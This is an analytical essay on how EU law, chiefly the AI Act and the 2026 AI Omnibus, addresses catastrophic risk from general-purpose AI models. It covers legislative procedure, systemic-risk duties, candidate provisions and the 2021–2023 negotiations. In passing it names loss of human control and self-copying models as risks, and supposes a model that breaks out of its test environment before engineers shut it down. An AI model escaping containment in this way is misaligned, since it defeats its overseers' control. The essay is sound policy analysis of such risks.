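# Provisions in EU AI law against catastrophic and large-scale risk

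## The EU's AI law and the kinds of provision it can contain

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, known as the AI Act. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. As an EU regulation, it binds companies and governments in all 27 member states without national laws to carry it out. It also covers developers outside the EU that place an AI model on the EU market. Most of the text concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications. A shorter part concerns general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. That part comes closest to dealing with catastrophic risk, the risk of very large-scale harm such as mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control over AI.

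Researchers, officials and some developers have proposed many further provisions against catastrophic and large-scale harm, from compulsory outside testing to licences for the most capable models. Even a strong provision does little if governments reject it or nobody enforces it, so its worth depends partly on how the EU makes law.

### How the EU makes a regulation

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes bills to amend the AI Act. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers of the national governments sit, cannot table such a bill themselves but can ask the Commission for one. Parliament and the Council then each draw up amendments to the Commission's proposal, and negotiators from the three institutions meet in closed talks, called a trilogue, to agree on a single text. Parliament votes on the agreed wording and the Council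 then approves Parliament's position, as the Council of the EU (2026) set out in a note on a recent file.

The AI Act took a little over three years to pass through these steps. The Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to European Sources Online, a database on EU affairs, the Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, which Parliament endorsed in March 2024 and the Council in May. The law appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette, on 12 July 2024.

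The first amendment went much faster. A Council document, *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026), dates the Commission's proposal for the AI Omnibus, the law that amended the Act in 2026, to 19 November 2025. The final text (Council of the EU, 2026) records that Parliament voted on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The law was published on 24 July, eight months after the proposal. But the negotiators had a deadline, because the rules on high-risk systems, which the Omnibus postponed, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Eight months is therefore a poor forecast for a proposal that has no such deadline and would put heavy new duties on developers.

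In the Council, most laws pass by qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* page, at least 55% of member states (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and those states must hold at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts as a vote against. A law therefore fails if thirteen states of any size withhold their votes, or if at least four states with more than 35% of the population do. Poptcheva and Devaney (2014), of Parliament's research service, explain that the four-state minimum limits the ability of large states to join together and stop proposals. Germany, France and Italy together hold nearly half of the EU's population, but they still need a fourth government to block a law. Because they need only one more, a provision that all three dislike is hard to pass.

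### Tiers of risk in the AI Act

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The top level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. The ninth ban, on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. The second level covers systems that are high-risk because of their intended use, such as recruitment, credit scoring or safety components of critical infrastructure. These systems are subject to strict duties and a conformity assessment, which checks them against the legal requirements before sale. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties; for instance, people must be able to tell that a chatbot is a machine. All other systems have no specific duties.

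These levels sort systems by what people use them for. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and the Act treats such models in a separate chapter. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up edition of the amended text, shows how that chapter works. The provider, meaning the company that develops a model and puts it on the market under its own name, must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models "with systemic risk":

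- to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Providers can use the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025, to show that they meet their duties.

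### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The Act uses the term systemic risk for large-scale danger and does not define catastrophic risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the definition of systemic risk in point 65. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the companies and people who use products built on the model.

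Systemic risk covers more kinds of harm than catastrophic risk does. The European Commission's *Recital 110* page (a recital is an explanatory paragraph before the articles of an EU law) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, models that copy themselves, and failures of human control. It also lists bias, disinformation, loss of privacy and the spread of illegal or discriminatory content. The largest event it describes is a chain reaction that could affect "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or an entire community. The list is open, so a pandemic or a permanent loss of control could also count if it met the definition in Article 3. But the definition does not rank a pandemic above the widespread distribution of discriminatory content, so a provider that worked hard on discriminatory content could claim to be addressing systemic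 risk.

In another respect the Act's term is narrower, because it applies only to certain general-purpose models. A specialised program that only designs toxins might help to kill a great many people, but it is not a general-purpose model and so creates no systemic risk in the legal sense. Article 3 defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. On a literal reading, a model that could help to build a biological weapon falls outside this definition once better models exist, though the weapon is as deadly as before. The fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP reduces this problem, because a model above it is still presumed to be covered however capable other models become.

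Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, so a small chance of an enormous harm can outweigh a near-certain minor one. The definition of systemic risk, however, counts negative effects only if they are actual or reasonably foreseeable. Experts disagree about whether loss of control is foreseeable, and a provider could use that disagreement to leave the worst outcome out of its assessment. How far the Act bears on catastrophic risk in practice depends on lower-level documents, above all the Code, that specify which systemic risks a provider must examine.

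### Candidate provisions

Proposals to reduce catastrophic risk through EU law fall under ten headings. Some would tighten an existing duty in Article 55, and others would add something the Act lacks.

| Provision | What it would do | Position under the AI Act, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of models | Settle which models carry the extra safety duties | High-impact models, presumed above 10^25 FLOP (Article 51) |
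| Risk assessment | Make providers look for dangerous capabilities and reduce the danger | Required (Article 55) |
| Security of model weights | Protect the learned numbers that suffice to run a model against theft | "Adequate" cybersecurity required (Article 55) |
| Incident reporting | Make providers tell the regulator about accidents and near misses | Required for serious incidents (Article 55) |
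| Outside evaluation | Have independent experts test models or check providers' claims | Article 55 requires testing, but not by an outsider |
| Approval before release | Forbid release until a regulator agrees | None; providers notify the Commission |
| Banned capabilities | Forbid models that can do a specified dangerous thing | Nine banned practices, none of them about weapons or loss of control (Article 5) |
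| Power to stop development | Let a regulator halt training or use inside the company | Article 2(8) exempts research and development before release |
| Liability | Make developers pay for the harm they cause | Outside the Act; the Commission withdrew a separate proposal |
| Enforcement capacity | Give the regulator staff, expertise and access | The AI Office supervises general-purpose models |

Provisions in the middle column sometimes differ from those in the right-hand column by only a few words. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the test for high-impact capabilities. The provider may argue that the model is nonetheless harmless, and the Commission can reject that argument. The article does not require the provider to wait for an answer before releasing the model, as a licence would. Incident reporting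 has a similar gap. Article 3 counts an incident as serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a model breaks out of its test environment and an engineer shuts it down before it causes any of these harms, the incident does not count as serious.

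### Legal routes, from easiest to hardest

The same provision can enter the law by different routes, and the route determines who has to agree. The six available routes are ranked here by how many institutions can block the provision.

1. Enforcing existing duties. The Commission needs no new text and no vote. Article 55 speaks of "adequate" cybersecurity and of evaluation that reflects the state of the art, and a regulator that insists on a demanding reading of such words can achieve a good deal.

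2. Commission guidelines. These explain how the Commission understands the Act, as its guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose models do. The Commission writes them itself. They cannot add a duty, and the courts may read the law differently.

3. Revising the Code of Practice. Article 56 gives the AI Office the task of encouraging the Code's review and adaptation, and no legislature has to vote. Companies do have to sign, however, and a signatory that dislikes a new commitment can leave and try to show by other means that it complies. The Code also has modest legal force. Recital 41 of the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the AI Omnibus, describes codes as having "limited legal effect": following one does not create a presumption that the provider complies, whereas following a harmonised European standard does.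 The Omnibus also took away the Commission's power to approve a code formally and give it general validity across the EU.

4. A delegated act. This is a binding measure that the Commission adopts under a power written into the law, and which either Parliament or the Council can veto. Delegated acts may change only "non-essential elements". For general-purpose models, the important power is in Article 51, under which the Commission must update the compute threshold and add benchmarks when technical progress requires it. Other powers cover the criteria for designating models and the contents of the technical documentation.

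5. Amending the Act. This takes the full procedure: a Commission proposal, a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council.

6. A treaty. An international agreement on AI would need the consent of governments outside the EU, including those of the countries where the leading developers work. Changing the EU's own founding treaties takes the agreement of every member state and ratification by each.

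The order is rough. Revising the Code is formally easier than adopting a delegated act, because nobody can veto a revision. But a Code that the largest developers refuse to sign may achieve less than a delegated act that Parliament and the Council let through. Article 56 still contains an option between the two after the Omnibus. If the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may set common rules for carrying out the existing duties, subject to a committee of member-state representatives. These rules would apply to companies whether or not they had signed the code.

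The easy routes work only with duties already in the Act. The first four routes could make risk assessment stricter, move the compute threshold, raise expectations for security and go some way towards outside evaluation. Approval before release, a ban on a capability and a power to halt development all need an amendment, because no existing article can support them.

The ninth banned practice shows that an amendment can quickly add a prohibition. The Commission's original mandate was simplification, but the law that came out of the trilogue also bans AI systems that generate intimate images without consent. Its recitals point to the spread of such systems since 2024. The legislators limited the ban carefully. According to the recitals, it does not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images, and a system not built for the purpose breaks the rule only when abuse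 is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. Legislators could write a rule on AI help with biological weapons in the same form. The political setting would differ a lot, since legislators could point to existing victims of abusive images, while the harm from AI-assisted biological weapons has yet to occur.

### Limits set by the EU treaties

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power. The AI Omnibus and most of the AI Act rest on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows laws that improve the internal market. Article 1 of the Act accordingly lists improving the internal market among its purposes, alongside a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. The law scholar Nathalie Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act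 as essentially product-safety legislation, which treats AI systems as products that must meet common rules before they circulate.

This legal basis is broad but limited. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled an EU ban on tobacco advertising because Article 114's predecessor gave the EU no general power to regulate the market; a measure had to remove real obstacles to trade or real distortions of competition. A duty on products that people buy and sell across borders passes that test easily. A duty on a model that a company trains and uses only inside its laboratory is harder to defend, although lawyers could argue that 27 different national rules on such models would split the market. The question has little practical effect for now, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Parliament and the Council can delete that exemption by amending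 the Act, but any new duty would still have to meet the limits of Article 114, which they cannot amend.

Smuha adds that because the Act harmonises requirements, member states may not impose national restrictions on AI unless the Act authorises them. A government that finds Article 55 too mild therefore generally cannot adopt a stricter national version.

Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves the member states' competences in national security untouched and excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. According to *Recital 24*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the military exclusion follows from the special character of defence policy and from Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the states. An amendment to the AI Act cannot change that Treaty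 provision.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion, so a developer that sells the same model to an army and to the public is still bound by the Act for its public sales. Cases that involve both public and national security are harder. The definition of systemic risk includes threats to public security, which the EU may regulate. A model that helps terrorists make a pathogen is plainly such a threat, but it is also a matter of national security. An article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, argues that the two are difficult to separate in practice and that the Act's failure to deal with the overlap risks legal uncertainty. The overlap is especially important for catastrophic risk, because a government could cite national security to try to keep EU officials away from tests of dangerous capabilities.

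### A test for ambition against feasibility

A simple calculation helps to compare a strong provision that will probably fail with a mild one that will probably pass:

*expected benefit = chance of adoption × chance of enforcement × risk reduction if obeyed*

The last factor is the share of the existing risk that the provision would remove if every provider complied. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose a licence requirement for the most capable models has a 10% chance of adoption, a 50% chance of proper enforcement if adopted, and would cut the risk by 40% if obeyed. Its expected benefit is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 2% of the risk. If compulsory outside testing has a 60% chance of adoption, a 70% chance of proper enforcement if adopted, and would cut the risk by 10% if obeyed, its expected benefit is 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.10, or 4.2%. Testing therefore has about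 twice the expected benefit of the licence, although the licence would remove four times as much risk if every provider complied.

The ranking of the two provisions depends heavily on the first factor, the chance of adoption. If the licence's chance rises to 21%, the two are level. At 30% the licence is worth 6% and ranks clearly higher. A serious accident could move opinion that far in a few weeks, and a change of government in a large member state could move it as far in either direction. Nobody can measure such a probability to within ten points, so the formula will seldom settle a dispute between people who judge the politics differently. Using it does require them to state which factor they disagree about.

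The formula also leaves things out, and delay is the easiest to add. If the risk is spread evenly over the next ten years and the licence takes four years to arrive, the licence misses 40% of the risk, and its 2% falls to 1.2%. Testing that arrives through the Code within a year loses only a tenth and keeps about 3.8%. (These figures are also invented.) The AI Act took three years, which suggests that delay matters for any provision that requires an amendment.

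A testing requirement could make a licensing requirement easier to adopt later, because it trains evaluators and gets companies used to dealing with outsiders. It could equally make licensing harder to adopt by persuading ministers that they have already dealt with the problem. Proposing a licensing requirement may also affect the chances of adopting a testing requirement, either by making testing look moderate or by provoking opposition to both.

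Some provisions have little value alone. A regulator needs test results to decide sensibly whether to refuse a licence, so a licence without evaluation would reduce risk by much less than 40%. Hiring fifty engineers for the AI Office would remove no risk directly and would score zero under the formula. But if the new staff raised the chance of enforcement from 70% to 90% for testing and from 50% to 80% for the licence, each provision would gain 1.2 points, and every other duty in the Act would gain something too.

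The estimates also leave out downsides, including the possibility that a developer keeps its best model out of Europe. This would protect Europeans from some misuse, but not from a catastrophe that began elsewhere and spread to Europe. The 40% assigned to a licence therefore also depends on the assumption that developers would apply Europe's conditions to the models they run in the rest of the world.

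## 2021–2022: From rules for uses to rules for general-purpose AI

The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence*, on 21 April 2021. Article 1 of the proposal lists bans on certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems, and transparency rules for systems such as chatbots and deepfake generators, but does not mention general-purpose models. The first recital, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, gives the internal-market purpose that the final Act kept.

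### Product safety and intended purpose

The Commission modelled the law on EU safety rules for goods such as toys, lifts and medical devices. Under those rules, a manufacturer states what a product is for, identifies the risks of that use, checks the product against the legal requirements and then sells it. The proposal applied the same steps to software. Article 3 defined a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system's legal category therefore depended largely on how its provider described it.

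A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product that already needed an outside safety check, such as a medical device. It was also high-risk if its intended purpose appeared in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. The provider of a high-risk system had to manage its risks, use suitable data, document the system, keep logs, allow for human oversight and achieve adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

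Most providers would have checked all of this themselves. In seven of the eight areas, no outsider had to check the system before sale. Remote biometric identification could require a check by a notified body, a government-approved independent testing organisation, but a provider that fully followed harmonised standards could avoid it. The Commission argued in its explanatory memorandum that expertise in auditing AI was only starting to develop, and that strong enforcement after sale could make up for the lack of outside checks. Smuha et al. (2021), in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI*, objected that the proposal gave providers "an inappropriately large role". They were writing about fundamental rights, but the objection is stronger for rare and severe harms, because enforcement after sale mostly finds faults in products that people already use.

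### Why general-purpose models escaped

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had offered through paid online access since 2020, shows how the proposal would have treated a general model.

1. OpenAI describes GPT-3 as a tool for producing and processing text. Annex III lists no such use.
2. Because the legal category follows the stated purpose, the model is not high-risk. OpenAI owes no risk assessment, documentation or testing under the law.
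3. A software company adapts the model to rank job applicants and sells the result under its own name. Annex III lists recruitment, so the product is high-risk and the software company is its provider.
4. The software company must now answer for the quality of training data that it has never seen. The law gives it no right to demand the data from OpenAI.
5. Someone else asks the model for help with making a pathogen. Nobody has marketed a product for that purpose, so there is no high-risk system, and nobody had a duty to look for the danger beforehand.

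The proposal did oblige providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but only of high-risk systems. In the subtitle of *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, Claire Boine and David Rolnick (2023) describe the mismatch as lawmakers "trying to fit a square peg into a round hole".

Critics disagreed about how fully the draft exempted developers of general models. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, thought the text left it unclear whether the developer of the general model or the downstream company had to meet the requirements, and warned of loopholes. The Mozilla Foundation later read the draft as having "effectively exempted" the developers of general models from several requirements. Under either reading, the company in step 4 is in a difficult position and nobody has a duty in step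 5, the step that matters most for catastrophic risk.

### The 2021 submissions

JD Supra, a publisher of legal commentary, counted 304 responses to the Commission's consultation on the proposal, which closed on 6 August 2021. Several came from groups that work on large-scale harm from advanced AI. The non-profit Future of Life Institute submitted its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021). Clarke and his co-authors worked mostly at two Cambridge centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

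The Cambridge submission never mentions catastrophe, despite its authors' interest in long-term risk. It refers to "societal harm", and its examples are mild, such as a digital assistant that steers millions of users towards particular products or ideologies. It does not propose licences or a power to halt development. The authors said they were "generally very supportive" and suggested edits to individual articles, which a negotiator could adopt without redesigning the law.

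#### General-purpose systems

The Cambridge group urged the Commission to "consider how to identify and regulate high-risk uses of general purpose systems now", before such systems dominated the market. It named GPT-3 and MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. The Future of Life Institute went further, calling for a "complete risk assessment of all of an AI system's intended uses" and an assessment of foreseeable misuse, according to the excerpts in *Literature note on Future of Life*, a reader's commentary on its submission. Nobody can completely assess a model with open-ended uses, but a law can name particular dangers that a developer must look for, and the EU later took roughly that course.

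The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, wrote in its submission that the Act's "focus on the intended purpose of the AI system inherently constrains governance" to a system's immediate surroundings (excerpted in *Literature note on "Trust in Excellence & Excellence in Trust"*). It also wanted to place the regulatory burden on "those with the most information available". That principle is a good reason to regulate the original developer, who knows how the model was trained and can test it before anyone builds on it.

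#### The high-risk list

The proposal allowed the Commission to add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight areas already listed. Clarke and colleagues wanted to delete that condition, point 1(a) of Article 7, so that the Commission could add systems "under areas outside of those listed in points 1 to 8". They also wanted societal harm to be a ground for adding a system. And they wanted fixed dates for reviewing the list, because arms-control regimes had often been slow to update their control lists. Smuha et al., who argued from fundamental rights, also insisted that the list of eight areas must be amendable.

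One legal argument for the narrower power is that regulating a whole new sector is arguably too essential a decision for a delegated act. The legislators kept the condition that a new use must fall within a listed area, which is in Article 7 of the Act as adopted in 2024. They also accepted fixed dates, and Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list every year. Defossez and Napier (2026), in *Is the EU AI Act future proof?*, still call the classification static and argue that a sound risk-management duty cannot make up for that.

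#### Manipulation

The proposal banned systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2022) recommended deleting the reference to subliminal techniques, so that the ban would also cover manipulation that people notice. It also recommended adding harm to society to the harms covered. It is difficult to say where persuasion ends and manipulation begins. In a first comment on the proposal, researchers at CSER had already called the limits of the prohibited uses "fuzzy" and asked how anyone would establish that an AI system was responsible for manipulating a person.

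Article 5 of the final Act also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and harm to groups, but the harm must be significant and fall on identifiable persons or groups. Election influence that harms no particular person or group probably remains outside the ban.

#### Incidents and technical requirements

Article 62 of the proposal required providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Clarke and colleagues asked for an "'AI safety incidents' database at a European level", which would hold anonymised versions of these reports so that the whole industry could learn from them. They also wanted users, unions, competitors and whistleblowers to be able to complain directly to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute also asked for developers to have the "right to voice concerns to a relevant supervisory authority" when channels inside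 the company fail. A database limited to Article 62 reports would have missed accidents with general models, because the proposal did not require their developers to report them.

Some of the Cambridge group's smaller edits in 2021 anticipated later law. The group suggested that the article on robustness mention red-teaming, another name for adversarial testing, and "alignment", the effort to make a system pursue the goals its designers intend. It also wanted the Commission to be able to update the information that providers enter in a public database, and gave training compute, a measure of the computing resources used in training, as an example. Three years later, training compute became the main test for which models carry the extra safety duties.

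#### A stronger central body

The proposal's European Artificial Intelligence Board was a committee of national supervisors, chaired by the Commission, with a mostly advisory role. Clarke and colleagues wanted the Board to be able to propose changes to the annexes and to include some members with expertise in monitoring AI progress. The Future of Life Institute thought the Board should be able to make changes "on its own and without restrictions", with help from a group of experts. A literature note on the institute's submission calls this too much power for one body. The EU treaties probably also rule it out, since Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union provides for delegating such powers to the Commission and mentions no other body. Clarke and colleagues' version would have avoided this problem, because the Board would only propose changes and the Commission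 would decide on them.

### The Council's drafts

Slovenia held the Council's six-month presidency in the second half of 2021, which made it responsible for drafting the compromise texts. On 12 October it asked the other governments for written comments on the first 29 articles within two weeks, and eighteen replied, according to the Council of the EU. The partial compromise that followed in November dealt mainly with Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, but it also added Article 52a, on general-purpose AI systems.

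Article 52a explicitly exempted general-purpose systems, whose status had been unclear. Putting one on the market did not by itself bring it under the regulation. But anyone who put the system to a regulated use under their own name, or built it into a product with such a use, became the provider and took on all of a provider's duties. The rule applied equally to open-source systems. A new recital described general-purpose systems as those that perform generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, question answering or translation, and stated that they had no intended purpose in the legal sense.

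The Slovenian approach had some merit because it gave developers and their customers legal certainty, and because many of the high-risk requirements make little sense for a model without a set use. It is hard, for example, to design human oversight for a system before anyone knows who will use it and for what. Including general-purpose systems in the text also gave later drafters something to amend. But the exemption left the developers with the most knowledge and money almost free of duties. Mozilla (2022) warned that this and similar proposals would let the burden of compliance fall on the small and medium-sized companies that adapt the models. A middle course would have required developers to watch for high-risk uses of their models, check them against the EU's register of approved systems and report any that were missing.

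France, which took over the Council presidency in January 2022, reversed the default. Its draft Articles 4a to 4c applied high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might end up in high-risk uses. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022), published that March, opened with general-purpose systems. In May, the institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) responded to the French draft by recommending changes to those articles and to the definitions. It mainly argued that the law should cover general-purpose software by default because companies can apply it to new areas "much faster than the EU can adopt new acts", as quoted in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022).

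The Czech presidency kept this structure but delayed its effect. The general approach, the negotiating position that ministers adopted on 6 December 2022, required general-purpose systems that "may be used" as high-risk systems to meet the high-risk requirements. This duty would begin only after the Commission adapted the requirements to such systems through an implementing act, a binding measure overseen by a committee of member states. The Commission had 18 months from the law's entry into force to do so. Based on the date the Act eventually entered into force, that deadline would have been 1 February 2026, six months after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply.

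Deferral probably made agreement easier, because governments could accept the principle and vote on the details later, but it left the content of the duties undecided. A second weakness was in Article 4c, which exempted providers that excluded all high-risk uses in their instructions. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to expect misuse. Even so, a careful company might have avoided the duties by adding a paragraph to its terms of service.

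For catastrophic risk, the trigger mattered more than the delay. Under the Council's text, the trigger was still whether a general model might be used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Help with a biological weapon is not listed there, so a model could have met every adapted requirement without anyone testing it for dangerous knowledge. The definition also covered many harmless models. Mozilla pointed out that the definitions then under discussion included pre-trained tools for tasks such as object detection, which Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sold as cloud services.

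The text was already settled when OpenAI released ChatGPT, six days before the ministers met. In 2023 Parliament drafted duties that applied to the model itself, and the Future of Life Institute (2023) was still pressing the negotiators over how to define general-purpose AI and divide duties along the value chain. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the EU decided after intense debate to regulate general-purpose AI at the level of the underlying model.

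### Whether EU rules spread abroad

EU rules do most to prevent a global catastrophe if developers also follow them outside Europe. The best-known argument that they will is the "Brussels Effect", legal scholar Anu Bradford's term. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied it to the proposed AI Act in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish a *de facto* effect, in which companies sell EU-compliant products elsewhere because one version is cheaper than two, from a *de jure* effect, in which other governments copy EU law. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, had produced both.

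They list five conditions that favour a *de facto* effect:

- a large EU market that multinational companies serve;
- rules stricter than those elsewhere;
- a regulator able to write and enforce good rules;
- demand that does not collapse when compliance raises prices or lowers quality;
- a high cost of maintaining separate versions.

The last condition depends on when in development a product has to change. If compliance requires a different design early on, a company that wants separate versions has to run two lines of work in parallel, so a single version for all markets looks cheaper.

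Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the regime. High-risk systems made up an estimated 5–15% of the EU's AI market, and they expected a *de facto* effect for some of these, including medical devices and some systems for managing workers. They thought it less likely for credit scoring, where markets are more regional. Foundation models, their term for large pre-trained general models, might also be affected, since a developer might want every product built on its model to meet EU requirements by default. They thought China, which had borrowed from EU law before, was more likely to copy the rules than the United States.

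Their fifth condition separates the safety duties for general-purpose models into two groups. A company cannot easily protect only the European copy of its model weights against theft, and the results of testing a model for dangerous capabilities hold everywhere. Restrictions on what a model will answer, or on who may use it, are much easier to confine to Europe. So the Brussels Effect should be strongest for evaluation and security, and weakest for rules on access and behaviour.

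One objection is that a company can keep a product out of Europe. Meta did this in July 2024, when it declined to offer its multimodal models there and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, although that dispute was mainly about data protection. A second objection is that the effect depends on companies wanting European sales soon. If a laboratory believes it is close to a decisive lead in capability, a year's revenue from Europe may have little influence on it, and this is the situation in which safety rules matter most. A third is that mistakes in the rules spread along with the good rules. Siegmann and Anderljung acknowledged this and concluded that getting the regulation right would become "a matter of global importance".

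By 2026 the Act had spread only modestly into other countries' laws. *The European Union A.I. Act 2024* (2025), from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, still described the Act as a potential template for other states. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders*, written while the AI Omnibus was still a proposal, found mixed reactions. India looked to the Act for inspiration, particularly its risk tiers and human oversight rules. Some South African civil society groups warned against adopting European approaches uncritically, and China had developed its own safety framework. The Trump administration had taken a largely hands-off approach and tried to block state-level AI laws, though opinion polls suggested that Americans supported rules like the EU's.

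Elcano puts part of the blame on the Act's coverage. It checked nine kinds of malicious use and found only one, state surveillance, extensively regulated. Four had no direct coverage: biological and chemical weapons, deliberately released rogue AI, autonomous weapons and the concentration of power. The gaps make some sense inside the EU, where other laws already deal with much of this, but a country that copies only the AI Act does not get those laws. The Omnibus has since closed one gap that Elcano noted by banning systems that generate intimate images without consent.

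This explanation seems to me weaker for the United States than for countries that were considering the Act as a model. Washington objected to regulation itself, and fuller coverage of malicious use would hardly have changed its position. Siegmann and Anderljung had in any case thought the United States less likely than China to imitate the Act. Elcano's evidence also concerns governments, so it doesn't show whether American developers apply the testing and security they carry out for Europe to their models worldwide.

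## 2023: Which models the extra duties should cover

In 2023 Parliament attached duties to the general-purpose model itself, regardless of its possible uses, and the negotiators then had to decide how many models those duties should cover. By December they had settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which still largely determines which developers must look for catastrophic risks.

### Parliament's text on foundation models

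Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Its new Article 28b covered "foundation models", meaning models trained on broad data at scale, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. Before releasing such a model, a provider had to:

- identify, reduce and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained;
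- train only on data whose sources and possible biases it had examined;
- reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity, and test for them;
- document the model, instruct the companies building on it, run a quality management system, limit energy use and register the model in an EU database.

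Unlike the 2021 proposal, Parliament's Article 28b would have required OpenAI to check before release whether GPT-3 could help someone make a pathogen. But Parliament mentioned involving independent experts only as an example of a suitable method, so a company could have done all the testing itself.

Large-scale risk had entered the political debate by then. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and in May leading researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. One viewer of Parliament's debate on 13 June, Effective Altruism Forum contributor Ariel, was surprised at how many speakers brought up the letters and existential risk. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute gives more of the credit to ChatGPT. His *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed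 Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026) argues that critics had spotted the gap in 2021 and that ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore".

The weakness of Article 28b was that it had no size limit, so a university had the same duties for a small language model as OpenAI had for GPT-4. Parliament took a first step towards solving this by requiring providers to document the computing power they used and having a new AI Office issue guidelines on what counted as a large training run.

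### Industry's open letter and the case for a narrower class

On 30 June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies including Airbus, Siemens and Renault, published an open letter against Parliament's text. They objected that it would regulate foundation models heavily regardless of their use, and that the cost and liability risk would drive developers and investors out of Europe. They wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to an expert regulator.

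The critics were right that the standards were vague. Nobody in 2023 could have told a company what an appropriate level of corrigibility was, or how to measure it. Their complaint about cost was mostly about how many models the duties covered, so legislators could answer it by covering fewer models instead of weakening the duties.

In October, Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, written for the science-policy organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, proposed a separate class of "frontier models", defined at first by the computation used to train them. Smaller developers would avoid the heaviest duties. Because the class would cover only a handful of companies, the law could impose stricter requirements on them, including evaluation by independent experts. Bas suggested a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which seven existing models exceeded. That month, negotiators were discussing a similar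 idea, stricter rules for "very capable foundation models".

### The France–Germany–Italy paper

In November the governments of France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules for foundation models. In a joint paper they argued that the AI Act should regulate the application of AI, not the technology itself, and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, short documents on a model's capabilities and limits, which a governance body could check. There would be no sanctions at first, but the EU could introduce them later if companies broke the codes.

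The governments were also protecting local companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany objected to Parliament's approach, and both hoped to catch up with American developers. A flexible code is also easier to correct than a statute, which matters when nobody yet knows which tests work. But a code without sanctions is least effective against the developers most tempted to cut corners. The paper would also have left the burden on the smaller companies that adapt the models, as Mozilla had feared.

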